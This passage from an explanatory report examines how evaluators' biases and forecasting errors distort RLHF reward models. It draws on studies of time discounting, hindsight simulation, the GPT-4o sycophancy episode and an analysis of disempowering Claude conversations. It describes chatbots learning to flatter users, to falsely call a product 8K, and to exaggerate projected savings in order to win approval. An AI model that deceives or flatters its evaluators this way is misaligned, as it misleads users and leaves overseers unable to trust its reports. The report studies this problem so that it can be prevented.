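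The slowdown has probably ended. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because more developers refused to take part as they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. Because the measured speedup is unreliable, the experiment can't show whether developers still overestimate the benefit. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, which made the times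 for individual tasks less reliable too.

In a separate survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Both estimates can be true because AI leads people to take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that matter little, such as building a polished dashboard for a small dataset.

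The survey had no measured times to compare with these answers, but it did check whether they were consistent. METR worded two of the questions about value so that one answer should have been roughly the reciprocal of the other, but the answers were noticeably inconsistent with that relationship. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, though METR also considers it possible that they overcorrected or do different work.

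## How evaluators' errors enter a learned reward

To turn labels into a reward model, developers need a formula for how people choose. If people's choices differ from what the formula predicts, the fitting procedure adjusts the rewards to account for the difference.

### Adding up the steps

Most methods since Christiano and colleagues have used the same formula. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. If R_A and R_B are the partial returns of segments A and B, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

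P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

The modeled probability that an evaluator chooses A is the logistic function of the difference in returns, R_A − R_B. Equal returns give a 50% chance of choosing A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. The developer searches for the rewards that make the evaluators' actual choices most probable.

The formula allows for random mistakes, especially when two segments are close. But it assumes that people add up every step correctly and weight the steps as the developer expects, usually equally. One reason for equal weights, as *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* points out, is that nobody can know in advance which steps were responsible for a verdict, so spreading the credit evenly is the weakest assumption available.

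Suppose segment A yields rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and segment B yields 1, 1 and 2. One evaluator adds up each segment's rewards correctly. Another gives the second step half weight and the third step a quarter.

| | Rewards | Plain sum | Sum with weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Segment B | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of choosing A | | 27% | 73% |

### An error about time becomes an error about value

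The formula has nowhere to record that the second evaluator marks down late rewards, so the fitting procedure marks down the rewards themselves. Suppose one kind of benefit always arrives at the first step and another always at the third. A reward model that uses plain sums can reproduce this evaluator's choices exactly by giving the early benefit its true reward and the late benefit a quarter of its true reward. In general, if w_t is the evaluator's weight on step t, an effect that always arrives at that step gets

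learned reward = w_t × true reward

A late benefit worth 4 therefore gets a learned reward of 1, while an early benefit worth 3 gets a reward of 3. An AI system trained on these rewards will pursue the early benefit unless the late one is worth more than 12. Testing the reward model on new comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reward model would predict this evaluator's choices as well as any model could.

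Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so only the relative sizes matter. If every kind of effect occurred equally often at every step, the bias would lower all the learned rewards by roughly similar proportions and do little harm. It most distorts the rewards for effects with fixed timing, such as maintenance whose benefits always come late. The bias also makes a gradual loss, such as a user's declining skill, look less serious than it is.

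The error can also persist after the delay that caused it is gone. If the AI system later finds a way to deliver the late benefit immediately, the reward model will still score it at 1, because the fitting procedure treated the benefit as less valuable rather than as late.

### Random errors and shared errors

Random errors matter less as the number of labels grows. Evaluators who add correctly but choose noisily pick A in 27% of comparisons, and a developer can calculate the true difference of −1 between the two segments from that percentage. The estimate will usually be within about 0.45 of the true difference with 100 comparisons, and within about 0.045 with 10,000.

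If all the evaluators instead use the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25, they pick A 73% of the time and the estimate settles at +1. This estimate is just as precise, so collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. High agreement between evaluators doesn't rule out this error, since people who share a bias agree with one another.

Carelessness has a milder effect. If evaluators who add correctly choose at random in a tenth of the comparisons, they pick A about 29% of the time. The estimated difference shrinks to about −0.89, but B still ranks higher.

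Opposite biases can also partly cancel, so it matters whether evaluators err in the same direction. In the pension experiments, the gap between selling and buying prices was mostly in one direction, which suggests a shared error. Nobody has tested whether people who rate AI systems make the same error.

Training the AI system can then increase the effect of a bias. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between quick fixes, which are worth 1 an hour immediately, and maintenance, which is worth 2 an hour later. If evaluators give late benefits a quarter of their proper weight, the learned reward is 1 an hour for quick fixes and 0.5 an hour for maintenance.

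| | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: five hours on each | 7.5 | 15 |
| After training: ten hours of quick fixes | 10 | 10 |

The score rises by a third while the true value falls by a third. The evaluators only undervalued maintenance, but the trained agent does none, because training pushes it towards whatever scores highest.

The same bias would be harmless if maintenance were worth 5 an hour. The learned reward for maintenance would be 1.25, still above that for quick fixes, and the agent would rightly spend all its time on maintenance. A bias affects the agent's final behaviour only if it changes which option scores highest, so its size alone is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

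### Judging where a segment leads

People may choose A because they expect better things to follow from it, not because they failed to add up the rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues that partial return leaves out this kind of judgement, and proposes a formula based on regret instead.

Let V(s) be the largest total reward that an agent could still expect to collect from state s. When actions have certain results, the regret of a segment is

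regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

Regret measures how much worse off the agent is than if it had acted perfectly throughout the segment. The regret model uses the same logistic function as before, but in this model people tend to prefer the segment with less regret.

Suppose two delivery vans receive a reward of −1 for every move. One makes two moves towards its destination and the other makes two moves away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard formula treats them as equally good. But the van that moved closer has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4 because it has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back to where it started.

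The two formulas can also give different rankings when harm has not happened yet. If the video stops while a car is speeding towards a wall, that car has received no penalty, while a car that narrowly escapes with a scrape has received a small one. Partial return therefore ranks the speeding car higher, whereas regret ranks it lower, as most people probably would.

To test the two formulas, the researchers used a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. Ordinary moves cost $1, brick roads cost more, and some squares contain coins or roadblocks. People recruited online learned these values and practised driving the van. They then compared pairs of three-move segments. For each pair, they could choose one segment, call the two the same or say they couldn't tell.

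The researchers collected data from 143 people and discarded the data from 93 who failed a comprehension test or preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep. The other 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences. The table compares how well different formulas predicted these preferences. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a formula gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better. The last column converts the loss to a typical probability.

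| Formula | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, rewards and end | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts evaluators' choices better than partial return does, though neither predicts any single choice well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas disagree, which made the test harder. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the predictions.

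In the last formula in the table, the best-fitting weight on the value of the end state is 0.94 when the weight on the rewards within a segment is 1. People therefore cared almost as much about where the van finished as about the rewards it collected on the way. The weight on the value of the start state is −0.53, whereas the regret formula requires −1. People subtracted only about half as much as they should have for the starting position, so they gave the van some credit for beginning in a good place. Comparing segments with the same start would remove this error.

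The choice of formula also affected what an AI system learned. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret formula led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial-return formula. With about 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected a second round of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return formula, which had produced driving worse than random moves with the first round alone.

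These results make it harder to conclude that an evaluator adds rewards incorrectly. Suppose segments A and B start in the same state, but A ends in a state from which the agent can collect 2 more than it can from the end of B. An evaluator who adds perfectly and looks ahead will value A at 3 + 2 and B at 4, and will choose A 73% of the time. The evaluator with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 chooses A equally often, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether an evaluator is looking ahead or giving later rewards too little weight.

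A developer could separate the two by showing pairs of complete runs that start in the same state and have no further consequences. For these pairs, the regret and partial-return formulas make the same predictions if each action has only one possible result, so a remaining preference for early rewards would suggest that the weights are the cause. The van experiment didn't test this. It also lasted only three moves and used people who had learned the exact value of every outcome, so it has little bearing on how well anyone judges 20 years of savings.

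### When a forecast becomes a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if evaluators already take the future into account, a reward model based on plain sums of reward learns each action's advantage instead of its reward. The advantage is the best total available after taking the action minus the best total available before choosing, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action.

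Treating these advantages as rewards does no harm if they are exact. An agent that picks the action with the highest advantage at each step still behaves perfectly, and it no longer needs to plan ahead because the advantages already account for future effects. Estimated advantages are riskier because an error can give the best action in some state a score above 0. The agent may then find a loop that earns a positive total on each pass, which gives it a reason to keep repeating the loop. Knox and colleagues conclude that treating advantages as rewards is not very harmful once developers deal with this problem, but their experiments used computer-generated preferences that followed the regret formula.

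They also use this idea to interpret the practice of scoring each chatbot reply as a separate step, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This looks short-sighted if the score is an ordinary reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the evaluator has already allowed for what comes later.

In the purchasing example, action B has an advantage of 0 for an evaluator who discounts at 3% a year, and action A has an advantage of −$6,030, the difference between their present values. At 12%, A has an advantage of 0 and B an advantage of −$2,920. At either rate, the evaluator has to add up 240 payments to compare the actions. The reward model doesn't have to do this, but it can't correct an evaluator who adds them up wrongly.

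The regret formula also assumes that evaluators know how the best possible agent would continue. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) relaxes this assumption with a formula that adds the rewards in a segment to the future reward the evaluator expects from the segment's final state, even if that expectation is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same formula. A learner that uses plain sums of reward instead can treat means as ends and become misaligned.

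For example, an evaluator may approve of a segment that ends with an agent signing a supply contract, because the contract should save money for years. A plain-sum reward model may attach the value of those savings to the signing itself. The agent would have a reason to sign more contracts, whether or not they saved anything. This error overvalues an anticipated benefit, whereas the evaluator with declining weights made late benefits look too small. A developer who knows only that a reward model uses plain sums therefore can't tell which way to correct it.

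### Changing how people choose

Developers can keep their current formula and try to get people to follow it, rather than look for a better one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

In one experiment, people compared segments: about 40 saw each segment's partial return, about 40 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Both displays moved people's choices towards the formula based on the figure shown, and the resulting reward models generally improved. This shows that people will use a correct total when they have one, but a developer would already need to know the reward to calculate that total.

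The researchers then taught people to calculate one of the two figures themselves, with ten people in each group. Again, both groups followed their formula more closely than untrained people did. But the reward model learned from people trained on partial return was worse than the one learned from the untrained group. The researchers attribute this to the partial-return formula, which leaves parts of the reward undetermined even when people follow it.

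Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every reward. If that constant is 2, the reward for each move becomes 1 instead of -1, and a van can collect more reward by driving around forever than by reaching its destination. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, although their results table marks this case as a deterioration.

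Training in one game carried over to a different game for partial return but not for regret. People trained to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate and follow the formula, so they may have been tired. Yet untrained people in the new game matched the regret formula better than trained people matched partial return. People seem to judge prospects more naturally than they add up rewards, though adding up rewards seems easier to teach.

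Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return, compared with asking which path people preferred. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, a question meant to encourage judging outcomes moved people significantly towards judging decisions instead. Each of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the differences between questions may not be reliable.

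None of this training corrected evaluators' predictions about the future. An evaluator who learns to calculate partial return perfectly will still misjudge a stream if they enter the wrong monthly saving.

### Learning how an evaluator discounts

A developer could also fit the evaluator's weights along with the rewards, but different combinations of weights and rewards can produce the same labels. For example, a late benefit worth 4 to someone who gives it a quarter weight produces the same labels as a benefit worth 1 to someone who gives it full weight. Showing the same benefit early in some segments and late in others would distinguish the two cases, but a developer can show 20 years of savings arriving in the first week only in a hypothetical description.

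*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses the times at which a person switches between actions to infer how they discount future rewards. The method requires the reward to be known in advance. Developers who use RLHF don't know the reward, and they usually assume a discount rate in order to learn it.

For language models, the assumed discount factor may have no effect on the fitted reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* explains that a one-step segment has only one reward to add, so every discount factor predicts the same choices under the partial-return formula. The labels then contain no information about which factor to use in later training, although that choice can change which behaviour is best.

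The paper suggests using the evaluator's discounting both to learn the reward and to train the agent, but describes this advice as speculative. A mismatch can discount a late benefit twice. In the three-step example, the evaluator's discounting has already cut the late benefit from 4 to 1 in the plain-sum model. If the developer then trains the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the benefit counts for only 0.81.

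A single discount factor may not describe people. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. At first, joining and then exercising is worth 1, and going home is worth 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −1 and going home is still worth 0, so they go home. Only exponential discounting, which reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each period of delay, rules out such reversals.

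Two evaluators who think like this could give opposite labels if one rated the whole plan in advance and the other rated each step as it happened. A reward model with a constant discount rate can't represent both judgements. Even a formula that fit both wouldn't determine which label to follow.

### How wrong the reward can be

Since no formula will describe evaluators perfectly, developers need to know whether a slightly wrong formula leads to only a slightly wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The paper studies systems that learn from watching people act rather than from comparisons, so its results apply to RLHF only by analogy.

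The pessimistic result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions. In these tasks, the real person can differ from the assumed one by an arbitrarily small amount, and the squared error in the learned reward can still exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. But the proof relies on a contrived person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the dataset and almost nowhere else.

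The optimistic result requires people to respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. If θ is the true reward, θ̂ the learned one, and D the average gap between the assumed and actual probabilities of people's actions, then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here c measures how sharply people's actions distinguish one possible reward from another. If the condition holds, reducing the error in the human model lowers the upper bound on the error in the reward. In simulated navigation tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, the reward error fell as the model of the person improved. The same happened with a simulated pilot trained on landings by ten real people.

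For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D. If the person discounts by γ per step, the developer assumes g, there are n possible actions and no reward is larger than R, then

D ≤ 2nR × |g − γ| / ((1 − g)(1 − γ))

The denominator makes this limit much less useful for long streams. With two actions and rewards no larger than 1, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.6 give a limit of 2. Annual discount rates of 3% and 12% correspond to monthly factors of about 0.9975 and 0.99, which are much closer together but give a limit of 1,200, far too high to be useful. The actual error could be small, but this theorem can't guarantee that when the effects last for decades.

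Simulations suggest that the type of error matters more than its exact size. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave simulated people various biases, including short-sightedness and a form of duration neglect that meant judging a run by its best moment instead of its total reward. When the learning system assumed these people's errors were merely random, its beliefs about the reward could end up worse than its initial guess.

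In one simulation, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The learner assumes that the person considered both and concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. A developer would make the same mistake by treating a preference for $12,000 now as evidence that the evaluator had weighed all 240 monthly savings.

Knowing that the person was short-sighted helped the learner a great deal, even when it assumed the wrong degree of short-sightedness or used the wrong formula for it. When the learner modelled the bias correctly, the bias could even make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, far-sighted drivers behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward. Short-sighted drivers overtook only when they cared a lot about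 speed, and their behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify the reward.

This is encouraging for developers who know which way their evaluators err. But in the pension experiments, people offered low prices to buy a stream of payments and asked much higher ones to sell it, so a correction for general impatience could improve labels from one task and worsen labels from the other. Chan and colleagues used simulated people whose biases they had chosen, whereas real evaluators probably have several biases at once.

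A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was able to consider. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys the product with flashy packaging because they can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, such a mistake can push the learned reward towards the opposite of the true one.

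If evaluators see two agents' confident reports but not the savings each predicts, they may favour the more persuasive report because they have little else to compare. The reward model may then learn to score persuasive reports highly, regardless of how much the agents eventually save.

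## Ratings given before the consequences arrive

People in the pension experiments knew they were pricing $100 a month but had trouble converting it into a single figure. Someone who rates an AI's answer right away usually has a different problem, which is guessing its consequences. An evaluator who expects action B to save $150 a month, when it will actually save $100, will overvalue it even if they use a spreadsheet to do the calculation.

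An evaluator gives a foresight rating before knowing the consequences of an AI's output, and a hindsight rating after seeing real or simulated consequences. If nothing else changed the evaluator's mind in between, the difference between the two ratings shows how far off the evaluator's forecast was.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors in evaluators' forecasts are systematic, because evaluators get much of their information from the AI system itself. Systematic errors matter more than random ones, which average out over many labels.

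### How a chatbot can raise its own rating

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes an action C that will save $60 a month for 20 years. At 3% a year, this is worth about $10,800, less than the $12,000 from action A. The agent could earn more approval by finding larger savings, or by reporting that C will save $100 a month, which would make C look worth about $18,000. An evaluator who can't check the projection will approve equally of real and exaggerated savings of the same size. Exaggerating is usually easier, so training on that approval favours optimistic projections, even if nobody intended it to.

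Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two quantities. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution that a customer needs, and let z be the customer's state of mind after talking to a chatbot. U(s, z) is what the customer can expect to gain if the world is in state s and they act on the chatbot's advice. In simplified notation:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

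hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the customer gives to state s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability from a separate world model that was not given the conversation. Both formulas include z in the gain, because advice affects what people buy and a chatbot should get credit for leading them to a good purchase. But in the foresight value, z also affects the probabilities, so a chatbot can raise its score by changing what customers believe without improving what they get.

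With the researchers' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator doesn't have to predict the outcome. The chatbot talks to a real or simulated customer, who then decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has the right resolution. The evaluator sees this outcome before choosing the better of two conversations, and these choices train the chatbot in the usual way.

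The simulated outcome may be wrong. If the world model predicts that action C will save $70 a month, C will look worth about $12,600 and the evaluator will wrongly prefer it to A. But the agent can't increase this error by exaggerating in its report, because the world model doesn't use the report as input. Simulated hindsight therefore removes a reason to mislead the evaluator.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in value between two ways of behaving can be wrong by at most

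γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. When γ is 0.9, 20 steps of hindsight reduce this limit from 9 times the range of rewards to about 1.1 times. With monthly steps and a discount rate of 3% a year, a full year of hindsight reduces it only from 400 times the range to about 388. A one-year simulation of action B would show savings of $1,200, and an evaluator who judged by that figure alone would choose A.

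### A test with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the method in an imaginary online shop. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but customers had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The researchers call this score true utility.

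Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, simulated the customers and the outcomes and provided 10,000 comparisons for training. A smaller chatbot trained on the large model's immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true utility of its customers' purchases averaged −0.71. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction averaged 0.41 and utility 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the smaller model simulated the outcomes itself, though less accurately. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

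In one example, a customer needed an 8K television. Two of the three on offer were 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. The description of the third, at $1,010, did not specify a resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the cheapest one was 8K, and the customer chose it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the one at $1,438.

The researchers then had 200 people each shop once with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

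| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which is too little to tell them apart. With about 100 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.14. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly for the other (p = 0.47). The ratings therefore gave some information about a chatbot that answered accurately, and little or none about one that had learned to please. A developer who has only immediate ratings can't easily tell which kind of chatbot they have.

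These participants judged finished chatbots, and their ratings weren't used in training. The researchers did check the simulated evaluator against people, and its preference matched that of the majority of 30 participants in each of ten scenarios. But ten scenarios is a small number, and the check covered only immediate preferences about shopping.

The study also does not test how people judge a stream of effects, because its outcome was a single purchase that either met a requirement or didn't. Participants learned the result within about five minutes and had nothing to add up. An evaluator who saw 240 simulated monthly savings would no longer have to forecast them, but could still misjudge their total value, as the people who advised Mr Jones did.

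Another weakness is that customers in the main version of the method learned only about the product they had bought. Liang and colleagues report a case in which the hindsight-trained chatbot told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although one at $770 had them too. The customer bought the $950 model and had no reason to complain, because it met the requirement. Evaluators who see the consequences of one action don't learn what a better action would have achieved. The researchers also tried giving the simulated customers full information about all the products, which would be harder to do outside a simulation.

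### Ratings two days later

Real outcomes avoid the errors of a simulation, but they arrive slowly, and evaluators may never connect them to the AI's advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues relied on related emails to make this connection in their two-week study of eight people. Only 71 of the 182 recorded chatbot conversations (39%) got a second rating. Advice that never led to a matching email got none, however it turned out.

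As well as the fall in trust, most of the changes in other ratings were unfavourable:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the 71 conversations were independent, 29 falls in clarity and no rises would be almost impossible by chance. Yet the p-value is 0.068, which is what the usual approximation for this test gives when just four people all move in the same direction. The researchers therefore seem to have compared people rather than conversations. That is sensible, because one disillusioned person can lower many ratings, but it means a couple of different volunteers could have changed the results. Testing five qualities also gives about a 23% chance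 of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if nothing had changed, assuming the tests were independent.

The interviews are more useful, because they show why people changed their minds. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe, found parts of it confusing and ended up with less food than expected, though this conversation was not among those that participants rated for the study. Another checked a school project against research papers and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. A third used a travel itinerary to narrow down the options but found it unreliable on hotel prices. All three learned something they could not have learned from the chatbot's answer alone.

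Other changes may have come from the study itself. One participant said the repeated surveys had drawn attention to how readily the chatbot agreed with people, which could lower trust even without a bad outcome. The study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings and that some people revise their earlier ones. But eight participants are too few to show how often immediate ratings are wrong, and two days is far too short to reveal a gradual loss of skill.

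### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. The company had to withdraw it later that month. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

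OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong. Within two days of the full release, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours.

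In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It promised to change how it collected and used feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. It also added tests for sycophancy and relied more on hands-on testing. It committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when users' ratings were good.

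This episode is evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer about a real product. It is weaker evidence about long-term harm, because OpenAI's accounts do not compare ratings with what later happened to the people who gave them. OpenAI also made several changes at once in the update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Measuring long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem either, since people can stay satisfied with an assistant that is slowly making them worse at their jobs.

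The expert testers had not seen any long-term consequences either, but their impressions were a better guide than the users' approval. The testers were experienced at judging model behaviour, whereas the users had only shown whether they liked the answers. This suggests that foresight ratings depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they are looking for.

### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

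A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), compares users' approval with signs of harm. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025, and more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers looked for conversations that might disempower people by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their values. For example, a chatbot might confirm someone's delusion, declare their partner "toxic" or write a breakup message that they send word for word.

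An AI model classified the conversations. In a validation test, more than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%).

Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some conversations contained signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message drafted by Claude. Among these, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when the harm concerned value judgements or actions, but above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

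The researchers compared different conversations instead of asking the same people twice, so this is not a before-and-after test. They also used regret as one sign of harm, so the low ratings in those conversations partly reflect how the conversations were chosen. Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may be unusual and tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a less risky answer.

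The result for false beliefs matters most for hindsight ratings, because waiting helps only if the evaluator finds out what happened. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory that Claude confirmed has no reason to lower their rating, however long a developer waits. A manager who never learns that the purchasing agent's projected savings failed to appear would have no reason to either.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and picked those that scored highest with a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor raised it substantially. That result is less worrying than if the reward model gave such answers higher scores, but it means the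 model offers little protection against them.

### Alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training that focuses on immediate preferences and gives too little weight to later consequences. They argue that the benefits of AI tend to arrive early, when a rating can capture them, while many of the downsides build up through repeated use.

| | Early benefit | Possible later cost |
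|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less mental effort, faster work | Weaker recall, judgement and expertise |
| Relationships | Companionship, help with difficult conversations | Less patience with other people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence on the chatbot |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, freedom to explore | Less trust in one's own judgement |

The harms can also affect people other than the rater. If people stop working through problems themselves, they may contribute less to the shared knowledge that others rely on. A user can't be expected to account for this when giving a thumbs-up, even if they could foresee every effect on their own life.

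Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example close to a stream of small losses. Someone keeps asking a chatbot about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour, and each time it replies that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer may be reasonable and comforting, but over several weeks they can delay an honest look at the relationship. An evaluator who sees one answer at a time has no obvious reason to mark it down, because the harm comes from the repetition.

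Both papers argue from other people's research and do not test a new training method. Anderson and colleagues cite one study in which people readily followed AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve, and another in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on AI and less inclined to be considerate. These findings make the argument plausible, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from training on immediate ratings. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training is only one of the causes, and that long-term effects are hard to trace to particular model behaviours because so much else happens in people's lives.

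### The case for immediate ratings

The main reply to this argument is that immediate ratings are cheap to collect, plentiful and often right. OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preferences as a reasonable target for coding, summarising and finding information. They propose that developers offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, without replacing the standard approach.

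Delayed ratings cost much more than immediate ones. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant between $40 and $100, or between $4.50 and $11 for each of the 71 follow-ups. The participants also filled in daily diaries, so a simpler system would cost less, but the contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues needed only a few seconds per answer. Some outcomes also take too long to be useful. Action B overtakes action A after almost twelve years, and by then the model that recommended it will be long out of date.

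A small number of accurate ratings can be worth more than a large number of biased ones. Suppose individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point. The average of 71 delayed ratings will typically be off by about 0.12 points, and the average of 10,000 immediate ratings by about 0.01 points plus whatever bias they share. The immediate ratings are better if that bias is smaller than about 0.12 points. In the shopping study, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by 1.09 points after the outcome, while the other chatbot's average barely changed. Because the bias in immediate ratings differed so much between the two chatbots, a developer can't measure it once and assume it will stay the same as training continues.

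Follow-up ratings may also require intrusive monitoring to find out what happened to people after a conversation, and training an assistant for someone's long-term good may mean overriding what they want. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should have to opt in, and should be able to choose whether the assistant challenges them and always be able to overrule it. These conditions make the approach less paternalistic, but they would probably leave out many people who enjoy constant agreement and see no reason to change it.

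Sharma and colleagues' results give some support to treating different uses differently. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to disempower, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. But their study did not look for defects in code, and a working program can contain a security hole that nobody finds for a year. It is probably better to distinguish uses by how soon their consequences appear than by subject. An evaluator can run a corrected spreadsheet formula and see at once whether it works, but a decision about a company's database structure may not cause trouble until long after the rating.

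## Judging long runs by AI agents

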